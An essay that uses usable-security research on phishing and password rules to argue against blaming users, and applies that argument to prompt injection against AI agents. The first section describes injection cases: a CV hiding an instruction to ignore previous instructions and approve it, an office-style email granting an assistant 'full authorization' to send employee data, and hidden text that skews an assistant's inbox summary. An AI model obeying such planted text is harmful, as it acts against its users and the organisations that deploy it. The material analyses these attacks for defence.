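# The Case Against Blaming Users in Security, and What It Implies for Prompt Injection

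## Phishing, prompt injection and the idea of a weakest link

In computer security, social engineering means deceiving or pressuring someone with legitimate access to a system into acting for an attacker. It needs no flaw in the software. Kevin Mitnick, a hacker who went to prison for stealing source code and later worked as a security consultant, told a conference that the favourite target was the company help desk. In his example, as reported by IT World Canada, the attacker finds an employee's name, calls the help desk and pretends to have lost a password to learn which questions the desk asks to check a caller's identity. The attacker then makes an excuse, hangs up and looks for the answers.

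Phishing is social engineering by message, usually to obtain a password or get the recipient to open a malicious link or file. NIST, the US standards agency, lists several definitions in its glossary entry for *phishing*. In the most exact of them, the victim follows a link to a counterfeit login page and types in a password, which the attacker uses to pose as the victim on the real site.

Security experts have long called people the weakest link. In *Why Do We Need It?*, the usability researchers Sasse and Flechais note how often experts use the phrase, and repeat Mitnick's remark that he hardly ever cracked a password because duping people was easier. The phrase is a fair description of where attackers go. A company that doubles the strength of its encryption gains nothing against a caller who can talk the help desk into a password reset. But the phrase becomes user-blaming when it is combined,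 as it often is, with the explanation that users are careless or ignorant and the remedy of changing the users while leaving the system as it is.

Researchers in usable security, who study how people use security measures and design measures to suit how people behave, have objected to blaming users since the late 1990s. In 2017 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre asked practitioners to stop using the phrase "weakest link", as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Are Humans the Weakest Link in the Security Chain?*. People still use it, and Michael Lieberman, co-founder of the company Kusari, complained in IT Brew's *Why some cybersecurity professionals are sick of hearing that humans are the weakest link* (2025) that it draws attention to whom to blame for an incident and away from the tools that could protect people.

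### Agents and injected instructions

AI agents now do some of the reading and clicking that employees used to do. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by sending email, browsing the web or running code. When the model writes a request to a tool, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The developer supplies standing instructions and the user supplies a task, but most of what the agent reads after that, such as web pages, emails and files, comes from other people.

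Prompt injection is text placed in what a model reads that makes it do something its user or developer did not ask for. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment tool that instructs a language model to score whether each candidate's CV meets the job's requirements. One candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the model also receives the hidden sentence and may act on it.

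This is an indirect injection, because the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and only writes text that ends up in it. In a direct injection, the attacker addresses the model, as a candidate would by telling the company's applicant chatbot to disregard its rules and book an interview. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) introduced indirect injection at a time when, as the paper pointed out, people assumed that whoever was prompting a model was its user. The difference determines who the victim is. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) uses it to separate jailbreaking, where the user tries to bypass the model's safeguards, from the prompt injections it studies, where a third party works against the user or the model's owner. These injections resemble phishing because in both, a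 stranger sends a message to someone or something with legitimate access and gets it to act.

Some job applicants do hide instructions to a model in their CVs. For *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched 196,682 real CVs for text that software can extract but a human reader cannot see, such as white type on a white page or letters one point high. About 1% contained some. More than 90% of those had only hidden keywords, listing skills and experience for a matching program to find, and no instructions to a model. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before screening with language models became common. The study's percentages imply that roughly 140 of the CVs, or one in 1,400, contained explicit instructions.

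A CV screener that only produces scores can at worst get a score wrong, but an agent with access to a mailbox can do more damage, and attackers have begun to write to agents much as they write to people. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email reads like an office follow-up. It refers to last Thursday's meeting, lists action items, and mentions in passing that the reader's assistant "has full authorization" to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. The attack worked half the time in testing. According to OpenAI, crude commands to ignore previous instructions have become much less effective, and the most effective real-world attacks increasingly look like social engineering.

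A single email can combine phishing with prompt injection. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one such campaign, analysed by the security company Barracuda. The email carried a password-protected attachment for the human recipient, with the password in the body, and hidden text for the recipient's AI assistant. The hidden text could make the assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent when it summarised the inbox. The design is clever because a person who would have ignored the email may open it after reading the assistant's summary. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

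### One sequence of tokens

A language model can follow instructions in a CV because nothing in its calculation reserves some text for commands and other text for information. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, written p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). The system picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. The developer's instructions, the user's request, the CV and the model's own earlier output are all part of x₁, …, xₜ.

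*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that developers put markers around each passage to show whether it comes from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, and that the model should use a tool's output without ever obeying it. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text, and training determines how far a model follows them. Ye and colleagues trained classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which source it attributes a passage to. In one conversation, passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as its reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The average was still 85% after the researchers relabelled the whole conversation as coming from the user, which shows that the style of the text had overridden the label. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*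 (2026) similarly describes labels, delimiters and written warnings in general as useful engineering that does "not create a hard security boundary".

Databases provide an example of a hard boundary. Many websites use what a visitor types into a form to build a database command in a language called SQL. If the program simply inserts the text into the command, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL into the box meant for a name and the database will run it, which is called SQL injection. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately. The database engine treats whatever arrives for the placeholder as a value, so if a visitor types "delete all records", it treats those words as a name. This holds for every possible input, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, and it does not depend on anyone recognising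 an attack.

A language model has no equivalent of the placeholder in a parameterised query. David C writes that "there is only ever 'next token'", and he therefore doubts that developers will ever rule out prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries rule out SQL injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the separation of instructions from data a cornerstone of operating-system security and treats achieving it for agents as an open research problem, "if attainable". Even if perfect separation stopped an agent from following any outside instructions, false information could still mislead it. The hidden keywords in those CVs, for example, are false or at least concealed information and contain no instructions.

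### How researchers count successful attacks

Since a model's resistance is a learned tendency, researchers measure it as a rate. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal, and the two shares can differ widely. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026), a document on the model's testing and safety, Anthropic reports on an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, with reasoning switched on and no added safeguards, 0.3% of the attempts succeeded, or about 24 out of 8,000. At least one attempt succeeded in 7 of the 40 scenarios, or 17.5%.

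Repeated attempts partly explain the gap. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.997²⁰⁰, or about 45%, and the attacker would have succeeded in about 18 scenarios. The actual number was lower, so the successes must have been concentrated in a few scenarios where the model was more vulnerable. The rate per attempt is relevant to an attacker with only one chance, while the rate per scenario is more useful to one who can send a new email every morning.

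Definitions of success vary as well. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. However, the competitors could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages a real attacker seldom has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore warn against reading their rates as the frequency of attacks in the world.

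Attackers can also change their approach when an attack fails. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the particular defence it faces. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) defines non-adaptive and adaptive attackers for agents that use websites. The non-adaptive attacker does not know the defence and uses a fixed pop-up and landing page. The adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, including its prompts and decision rules but not its weights, the numbers that training sets inside the model. This attacker can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and rewrite the attack after each. Giving the attacker this knowledge follows a standard security principle that a defence should hold even against someone who knows how it works. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that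 fixed attacks had stopped succeeding against leading models by mid-2025, but that adaptive ones still get through. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from a person who wants to get past it.

### What it means to blame someone

Blaming a person for a breach may only mean naming a cause, such as a clerk's click without which the breach would not have happened. But a breach has many causes, and the choice of which one to mention is rarely neutral. Wendy Nather, a strategist at Duo Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that humans are always the weakest link, but that those humans are often the people who build and design the technology. They built a web that people use by clicking links, and then told people not to click on them.

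Blame can also mean judging that someone should have done better and deserves criticism. That judgement depends on what the person could reasonably have done. Angela Sasse, co-author of the chapter that quotes Mitnick, places the fault with "the people who design security mechanisms that are too effortful and ineffective".

Blaming someone can also mean giving them the job of preventing the attack from now on. Companies do this whenever they respond to an incident with the kind of awareness training that Sasse calls an effort to "fix the users". They may do it kindly, without thinking anyone was at fault. The consultant Jessica Barker asked Infosecurity Magazine how staff in human resources and accounts are supposed to do their jobs if they cannot click on attachments to open CVs and invoices. Their job already requires them to open files from strangers, and vigilance, meaning continuous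 attention to signs of attack while doing another task, is additional work.

The first two senses cause little difficulty with AI agents. When a hidden sentence gets a candidate an interview, the model's response is plainly among the causes, and developers can decide how to build a screening tool without settling whether a model can deserve criticism. The assignment of the job matters most. A developer who trains a model to disregard orders in CVs, and then relies on that training to let it approve candidates, has given it the same task that the company gave the clerk in human resources. The developer could instead limit what the tool can do, so that a deceived model can do little harm.

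Some vigilance helps under either arrangement, since a wary clerk catches some phishing emails and a wary model ignores some hidden instructions. The disagreement is about whether anything else in the system is there to stop the ones they miss. Usable-security researchers concluded that it was a mistake to rely on people's vigilance for security. If they were right, is it also a mistake to rely on a model's?

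## The argument against blaming users

Over several decades, researchers built the case against relying on people's vigilance, mostly by studying passwords and email. The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. People often break security rules because of how the security mechanism works, and not because they are careless.
2. Security is secondary to whatever people are trying to get done, and they have limited attention and effort to give it.
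3. Ignoring security advice can be rational, because following it can cost more than the harm it prevents.
4. Designers and organisations control the conditions in which people make security decisions. Users mostly do not.

Conclusion: security must work given what people do.

### Premise 1: the mechanism often causes the rule-breaking

By the late 1990s, researchers knew that people chose short passwords and rarely changed them, and many security departments blamed this on carelessness. Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, asked users why they did this. They collected 139 responses to a web questionnaire, about half from one technology company and the rest from organisations around the world. They then interviewed 30 people at the technology company and a construction firm.

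Half of the respondents wrote their passwords down, and the other half skipped the question, so nobody denied doing it. Companies make employees change passwords regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working, but one employee said he wrote his down because he "was forced into changing it every month." Others chose simple passwords or a numbered series such as name1, name2, name3. Half of the respondents used linked passwords of some kind, which are easy to invent but also easy to mix up, so people wrote them down too. Adams and Sasse concluded that forced changes made passwords less secure overall.

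The rules also clashed with how people worked. The technology company issued individual passwords to employees who worked in groups and wanted shared ones. The construction firm used departmental passwords, even for personal information such as email, and its employees rejected this policy. These employees did care about security, since threats at the firm were plain to see and they took exemplary care of their own passwords.

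This evidence is self-reported, and people who break a rule have a motive to blame the rule. One interviewee admitted to using colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that the colleagues would be blamed if anything went wrong.

Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, avoided the problem by watching people who were trying to comply. They tested PGP 5.0, an email encryption program with a good interface by the standards of ordinary software. Each PGP user has a public key, which others use to encrypt messages to that user, and a private key, which decrypts them. Someone sending an encrypted message to five people therefore needs each recipient's public key.

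The twelve participants were experienced email users with at least some college education. Each played a political campaign coordinator who had to send the candidate's secret itinerary to five colleagues in a signed and encrypted email. They had 90 minutes and the manuals, and a researcher playing the colleagues answered their emails. Only four succeeded. Seven encrypted the message with their own public key, so none of the colleagues could read it, and only two of those seven corrected the mistake in time. Three sent the itinerary unencrypted, and one of them seemed to believe that the program had encrypted it for him.

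The PGP 5.0 study tested only twelve people and one program, but BuzzFeed News reported a similar result from a 2015 study of Mailvelope, a later tool reputed to be the easiest way to send PGP messages. Only one pair of participants in ten managed to exchange an encrypted message. That pair took the full 45 minutes, even though they were already somewhat familiar with PGP.

Some users are careless. Security staff at the telecoms company BT blamed its rising number of password resets on a few careless "repeat offenders", who needed six or more a month. Sasse, Brostoff and Weirich, in *Transforming the “Weakest Link”* (2001), analysed six months of helpdesk logs and found that 91.7% of resets came from everyone else. They also inferred that more than 90% of users could not cope, which does not follow, because the figure is a share of resets, not of users. The logs also miss people who keep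 their passwords on a note, since they rarely need a reset. Still, even if disciplining the repeat offenders had eliminated all their resets, about nine-tenths of BT's resets would have remained.

The same researchers did find carelessness, and even some pride in it. Some people they interviewed said they didn't just follow orders, and in some organisations ignoring the password rules had become a sign of seniority. Such people are compatible with the premise, as long as they don't account for most of the rule-breaking.

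### Premise 2: security competes with the work

Whitten and Tygar observe that people sit down at a computer to send email or browse the web, and want security to protect them while they do it. Sasse and colleagues call security an enabling task, which people have to complete before they can get to their real work. If its benefit is not obvious, people look for a way around it.

The researchers give the example of an aircraft designer who uses six systems, each with its own strong password that changes every month. One Sunday she could not remember a password or find anyone to help, so she missed a deadline and her boss reprimanded her. She now keeps her passwords on a note under her mouse mat, where an industrial spy working as a cleaner finds them. More awareness training would not have helped her much, because she already knew the rule and following it had got her into trouble. The BT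 employees whom the researchers surveyed had even more passwords than she did, with an average of 16 each.

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, turned this into a general account. They asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the burdens and benefits they expected compliance to bring to themselves and the company. The researchers proposed that each person has a limited budget of effort for security, which a company should manage as carefully as it manages money. They argued that people comply up to a threshold, beyond which compliance falls.

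If this is right, a new rule takes up not only time but also effort that people needed for following other rules. A company that approves twenty sensible rules one at a time could end up less secure than if it had approved only five. The column *Human factors* (2009) reports Sasse's point that the same burden weighs differently on different people and at different times. A password reset that takes fifteen minutes is a nuisance on most days, but it could lose a sale if an important customer is waiting for a quote.

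Seventeen interviews can show how employees think about these burdens, but not where anyone's threshold lies. There is more evidence that employees see security as conflicting with productive work. *Comply or die is dead*, a later study, analysed 126 employees' reasons for not complying and found this view again.

The budget isn't fixed either. Beautement and colleagues think that companies can influence how much effort employees are willing to give. Everyone Sasse and colleagues interviewed said that data such as payroll and health records deserved good security behaviour. Motivating employees better may help, but most would then have less effort left for the job they were hired to do.

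### Premise 3: ignoring advice can be rational

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research went further and argued that users are often right to refuse. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, starts from the fact that everyone who follows a piece of advice bears its cost, while only those who would otherwise have become victims benefit. Suppose that a fraction p of users fall victim to an attack each year, that each victim suffers harm H, and that the advice lowers p by Δp. The advice is then worth following only if

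cost per user < Δp × H.

Security experts tend to ask only whether Δp is above zero.

Herley's main example is the advice to check a web address for signs of phishing. At first users only had to be wary of addresses made up of numbers. Then phishers registered names like paypa1.com, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, and users had to look for misspellings. Later, phishers used addresses like www.paypal.com.evil.com, which belongs to whoever owns evil.com, so users had to learn to read the name from right to left. Honest companies also use addresses that don't contain their names. Bank of Ireland's customers did their online banking at 365online.com.

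Herley supposes that this checking takes each user a minute a day. He counts 180 million online adults in the United States and values their time at twice the minimum wage, or $14.50 an hour. He uses estimates that 0.37% of users fall victim to phishing each year and that direct losses total $60 million a year, and he assumes that each victim spends ten hours resolving the problem.

| | Per user per year | All US online adults per year |
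|---|---|---|
| Checking addresses for a minute a day | 365 minutes | $15.9 billion |
| Victims' time spent on clean-up | 2.22 minutes | $96 million |
| Direct losses to phishing | $0.33 | $60 million |

The 2.22 minutes (0.0037 × 600 minutes) are an average over all users, most of whom lose no time. Even if checking addresses stopped every phishing attack, it would take users 164 times as long as clean-up does now. Adding the direct losses brings the total harm to $156 million, about a hundredth of the cost of the advice.

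The minute a day is an assumption, and the other inputs are rough estimates from 2009 or earlier. But the gap is wide enough that the conclusion would hold despite large errors. Even one second of checking a day would cost about $265 million a year by the same method, well above the $156 million.

An individual user has even less reason to comply, because someone else usually pays. Herley found that most American banks reimbursed customers in full, and federal rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if they reported the loss within two days.

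One objection is that a person who bears none of the loss can ignore harm to other people. Nick Owen, commenting on *Rational Ignorance*, a blog post about the paper, argued that reimbursement makes people more careless with their card details and leaves merchants with the cost. Herley partly answers this by including all direct losses in the $60 million total, whoever bears them, so the advice fails the test for society as well as for the user.

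But the total leaves out indirect costs to companies, which Herley acknowledges can be larger. If a tenth of Wells Fargo's 48 million customers needed a password reset at $10 each, the resets would cost the bank $48 million. The omission matters more at work, where one employee's mistake can expose the records of thousands of customers. H could then be so large that a minute a day is worthwhile, even though the employee gains little from it. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who uses Herley's figures for consumers to excuse employees from following security advice. But the employer is asking for something of value, and should drop other demands to make room for it.

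Herley thinks much or even most of the advice is beneficial, and he notes that nobody should read the paper as encouragement to ignore security policies. He objects to experts treating users' time as if it had no value.

### Premise 4: designers control the conditions

The idea that security mechanisms should suit the people who use them is older than the web. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) included "psychological acceptability" among its design principles. As quoted in the textbook *24 Deadly Sins of Software Security*, the principle says the interface should be easy enough to use that people "routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly". People also make fewer mistakes when a mechanism matches their picture of what they are protecting. PGP is a good example of a mismatch. An ordinary lock opens and closes with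 the same key, so people who think of encryption as a lock may well use their own key, as seven of Whitten and Tygar's participants did.

*Stop Trying to Fix the User* (Schneier, 2016) applies the idea to security in general. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, begins with studies in which researchers scatter USB sticks around an organisation's grounds and count how many people plug them in. He asks why plugging in a USB stick should be dangerous, rather than drawing the usual conclusion that people need more training. The harmless malware in these studies installs itself because the computer runs it automatically, and a designer chose that behaviour and could change it. Like Wendy Nather, Schneier criticises the industry for teaching people to click on links and then telling them not to.

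Companies sometimes teach people to fall for social engineering in much the same way. In another of Sasse and colleagues' examples, a company sets up its computers so that IT support staff often have to ask employees for their passwords. An attacker phones, says he is from IT support and asks for a password. The employee has no good way to tell this call from a genuine request.

Users may also do everything right and still be harmed by a decision they never knew about. In 2009 RockYou leaked 32 million passwords, which it had stored as readable text. The magazine of the BCS Interaction Group asked whether users were to blame. Many of the passwords were weak, but strong ones would have leaked too.

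Those who control the conditions users work under can change them. *Human-centred security policy*, University College London's case study of its own influence, describes how research by Sasse and others contributed to new British password guidance in 2015. The guidance moved away from the usual practice of locking people out after three wrong passwords, and the researchers had suggested allowing ten. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre later called the old guidance unworkable, citing Sasse's calculation that following it was like memorising a new 600-digit number every month. The university had an interest in claiming credit, but the case study includes testimony from the centre that the research was part of its evidence.

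Organisations do not always want to change the conditions, because blaming users can save them money. Schneier (2009), in *IT Security*, gives the example of British banks that held customers responsible for fraud on their cards and accused some of them of committing it.

Some readers of Schneier's blog, where he reposted the 2016 essay as *Security Design*, thought he was letting users off too lightly. One compared computers to cars, which nobody may drive without instruction. Another answered that drivers can follow the advice "do not drive on the ice" because everyone knows what ice is, but users have to know something about how links work to follow "do not click on a malicious link".

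A better objection is that designers cannot make some decisions for the user. Another of Schneier's readers mentioned people who announce on Facebook that they are away on holiday, which may help burglars. Software cannot determine whether a particular person minds that risk. Whitten and Tygar make the same point about file sharing. A program can encrypt a connection automatically, but only the user knows which files they want to share and with whom.

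This is true, and it limits what premise 4 can show. The user has to make the choice, but the designer still decides how much the user can see when making it and what happens if the user does nothing. Whitten and Tygar's definition of usable security software is a reasonable standard for these cases. It requires that the people expected to use the software reliably learn what they need to do, can work out how to do it, avoid dangerous errors, and are comfortable enough with the software to keep using it.

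### What the conclusion claims

Schneier states the conclusion most exactly when he defines usable security as "creating security that works, given (or despite) what people do". A designer should find out how people behave when they are busy, including the mistakes they make, and build a system that stays secure when they behave that way. The argument accepts that people make mistakes, which is largely why the design matters.

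The argument also does not imply that education is worthless, although its proponents disagree about how much education can do. Adams and Sasse found that employees knew very little about passwords. One employee thought a stranger would be very unlikely to guess his wife's maiden name, but names are among the easiest passwords to crack. Adams and Sasse blamed security departments for telling users as little as possible, and called for training alongside better design. Herley replies that security experts are the people who most need educating about the risks. Schneier is the most pessimistic and thinks that attempts to fix the user will never succeed. The four premises are compatible with any of these positions, and trials are needed to find out what a particular kind of training achieves.

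The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that systems are easier to fix than people. One of Schneier's critics asked which was really more impossible. For USB sticks, the system is easier to fix, since a computer can simply stop running whatever is on them. The answer is less clear for an email that appears to come from the chief executive and asks the accounts department to wire money. Another reader, John Andrew, said he would warn his employees about such emails whatever the ideal design might be. He is surely right to warn them, but a company can also require a second person to confirm large payments through a different channel, so that the warning doesn't have to work every time.

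Some organisations now call people the strongest link in security instead of the weakest. This is kinder, but it can leave them with the same security duties. Even Sasse and colleagues, who object to blaming users, wanted every member of an organisation to accept responsibility for its security. They recommended telling employees that a breach could lead to job losses. They also recommended that, after a break-in through someone's account, the company investigate that person's past behaviour and punish any violations it found, whether or not they had led to the break-in.

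They did insist that a company make its rules workable first. That is a good answer for passwords, because a company can cut the number of passwords until people can manage them. It is less convincing for phishing, where the rule is to notice when someone is lying, because an employee can try hard and still fail. If one missed email is enough to let an attacker in, calling the employee the strongest link doesn't help them.

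## What phishing training achieves and what phishing-resistant login achieves

Most large organisations train employees to recognise phishing, usually in two ways. Once a year, employees take an online security course with videos and a quiz. Between courses, the organisation sends them simulated phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake. Researchers call this second method embedded training, and it relies on the plausible idea that people learn best just after getting something wrong.

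### The trial at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of both kinds of training at a large Californian medical centre. The organisation randomly divided more than 19,500 employees into five groups and sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. The emails came from a set of ten, and different employees received them in different orders. In four of the groups, employees who clicked on a link in the email saw a training page. The page was either static text or an interactive exercise, and its advice was either general or about the email the employee had just fallen for. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error message.

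Training reduced clicking by only 1.7 percentage points on average. Across the ten emails, about 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the trained groups. The trial was large enough that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the subject of the email affected clicking far more than training did, as five of the ten emails show.

| Subject of the email | Control group | Range across the four trained groups |
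|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Change to vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

If an organisation sent the vacation email in January, trained everybody, and sent the Outlook email in June, clicks would fall by more than nine-tenths even if the training did nothing. Without a control group, the organisation couldn't tell whether the training had any effect.

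Embedded training also misses most of the people who need it. In a typical month only about 10% of employees clicked, so the other 90% received no training that month. But by the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails.

Ho and colleagues studied the annual course by comparing employees who had taken it at different times of year. A simulated phishing email reached some people a week after the course and others eleven months after it. If the course taught people something that they gradually forgot, those who had taken it recently should have clicked less, but they did not. Because everyone had to take the course, there was no untrained group, so the comparison cannot rule out that the course worked and its lessons never faded. That is hard to believe, since earlier researchers found that people's scores on security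 quizzes fell back to their old level within four or five months of training.

Embedded training had little effect partly because few employees read it. More than half of the visits to a training page lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. They were no less likely to complete a repeat session than a first one, so they had not simply grown tired of the training. Ho and colleagues think people treat security as secondary to whatever they are using the computer for, which is the second premise of the argument against blaming users.

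The most encouraging result is that the few employees who had completed an interactive session were about 19% less likely to click on a later email than others in the same groups who had not. But employees chose whether to finish, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues reply that if carefulness explained the difference, employees who completed a static page should also have clicked less, and they did not. This reply is weaker than it looks, because an employee could complete a static page by scrolling down and pressing a button, while the interactive exercise required an answer to every question. Finishing the exercise is therefore better evidence that someone is careful. Ho and colleagues leave open whether the training caused the difference.

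### Why other studies disagree

Slides from Carnegie Mellon's CyLab Usable Privacy and Security Laboratory summarise the early evidence for embedded training, which came from laboratories. People who received embedded training made better decisions than people who received ordinary security notices, and a week later they still remembered what they had learned. They did not become more likely to mistake genuine emails for phishing. But laboratory volunteers have set aside time for the training, and in one early study that Ho and colleagues cite, they spent fifteen minutes on it.

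*Lessons From a Real World Evaluation of Anti-Phishing Training* (Kumaraguru and Sheng, 2008) reported that employees of a Portuguese company performed better within two days of training and that their performance had not declined after seven. But Ho and colleagues point out that the study had no true control group, so the later emails may just have been easier to spot.

Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues (2014), in *Going Spear Phishing*, repeated the experiment, with a control group, on 1,359 employees of an organisation in Washington, DC. They used training text from the student studies but not the comic-strip version, which managers thought unsuitable for the staff. The first email seemed to come from the company's timecard system, and 60% of recipients clicked on it. Among those who clicked, 34% of the trained employees clicked again on a second email three months later, compared with 36%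 of the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Here too, most people didn't keep the training page open long enough to read it. Some closed it because they suspected it was part of the attack. One employee shut down the browser with Task Manager and asked the security office what to do next. That was a sensible response to an unexpected web page, but the employee's suspicion had prevented the training.

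Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) found in *Phishing in Organizations* that training could even do harm. Over 15 months, 14,733 employees of a large company each received eight simulated phishing emails. Half of the employees saw a voluntary training page whenever they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the untrained half. The researchers later sent a questionnaire to 1,000 employees, and 151 completed it. Among those who remembered the training page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had blocked a real attack. This might explain the extra clicks, but there were too few answers to confirm it.

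Three years later, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), by a team including the same researchers, reported a small benefit and a likely reason for it. The team sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Some of those who entered a password on the fake site saw a training page. Others received no training but got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean a mandatory course. The control group received neither. Among employees who failed at least one test, 7.9% of the control group failed all three, compared with 0.7% of those shown the training page and 1.5% of those sent only the warning email.

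Lain and colleagues conclude that training works by reminding people that phishing exists, and that the content of the training adds little. Their interviews support this, since even employees who had failed repeatedly said they learned nothing new from the training page. The three percentages are weaker support because they represent ten people, one person and two people. Also, the email to the manager was both a threat and a reminder, and the trial cannot separate the two effects.

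If training is mostly a reminder, its effect should fade, and researchers who test people sooner should see a larger effect. The studies roughly fit this pattern. The benefit was clear after a week in Portugal, visible over six weeks in Switzerland, small with monthly emails in San Diego, and absent after three months in Washington. The studies differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive.

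Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested compulsory training at an American financial technology company. They randomly assigned 12,511 employees to a lecture with a quiz, the same lecture with interactive exercises, or no training, then sent each employee one simulated phishing email. Of the trained employees, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of the untrained.

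The paper's title overstates this result. Company rules required most employees to take the training, so the untrained group contained only 462 people, of whom about 45 clicked. By a standard calculation, the true effect of training could be anywhere from a drop of about two percentage points in the click rate to a rise of about three. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not the small one found in San Diego. Some detailed results also suggest that training helped more with the hardest emails than with easy ones, but these comparisons rely on even fewer untrained people.

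In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) make the best recent case for compulsory training. They followed more than 1,300 employees of a European holding company through 2024. Anyone who fell for a simulated phishing email had to complete a short course before going back to work. The success rate of the simulated attacks halved within six months.

Training may have caused part of this halving, but the study cannot show how much, because Tóth and colleagues compared employees with their own earlier performance and not with an untrained group. The success rates of their 31 emails ranged from 0% to 36%, so a different mix of emails from one month to the next could change the average considerably. Many employees also take leave in July and August and read less email then.

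Organisations that run simulated phishing can easily misread their records. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 campaigns among 19,341 university employees. Those who clicked on one email, and therefore saw a training page, clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. People who click once tend to click often, so this difference does not show that the training page doubled their risk.

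After adjusting for such differences, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing a training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The increase largely disappeared when the page used emotional framing or explained how to report a suspicious email. Every click led to a page, so we cannot tell from the records what would have happened without one. The results do suggest that the design of the page matters, and that trials of particular pages do not settle what a better one could achieve.

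Other kinds of training have had some success. Hydari and colleagues mention trials of mindfulness training, which can improve behaviour, although the gains may fade or not carry over to new kinds of email. Ho and colleagues cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. The study is weak evidence about training itself, because organisations that take training seriously probably take other precautions too.

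The randomised trials in workplaces suggest that phishing training, as organisations now deliver it, has an effect between slight harm and an improvement of a couple of percentage points. Nobody has shown that all possible training fails, but an organisation that buys an ordinary package should expect roughly the San Diego result.

### One click in fifty inboxes

A reduction of two points might still be worth having, depending on how many people an attacker can write to and how many of them the attacker needs to fool. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre writes that testers hired to break into an organisation, like real attackers, often "only need one person to fall for a ruse". The opening of his post, *Telling users to 'avoid clicking bad links' still isn't working*, appears in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Phishing Defenses*.

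Suppose an attacker sends the same email to n people, and each of them clicks with probability p. One person avoids clicking with probability 1 − p. If the n people decide independently, the probability that all of them avoid clicking is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so

probability of at least one click = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Training that cut the typical San Diego rate of 10% by two percentage points would leave 8%. The rate would also fall to about 8% if everyone got the 19% reduction seen among people who finished the interactive exercise, generously assuming that the exercise caused it. The formula gives these results for an email to 50 people.

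| Chance that each person clicks | Expected number of clicks | Chance of at least one click |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 99.5% |
| 8% | 4 | 98.5% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 92.3% |
| 1.8% | 0.9 | 59.7% |

Training lowers the attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, which leaves success nearly certain. Even if training halved the click rate, as in the study by Tóth and colleagues, the attacker would still succeed more than nine times out of ten. The last row uses the click rate for the least convincing email in San Diego. To bring the chance of a click down to 5%, each person would have to fall for only about one phishing email in a thousand.

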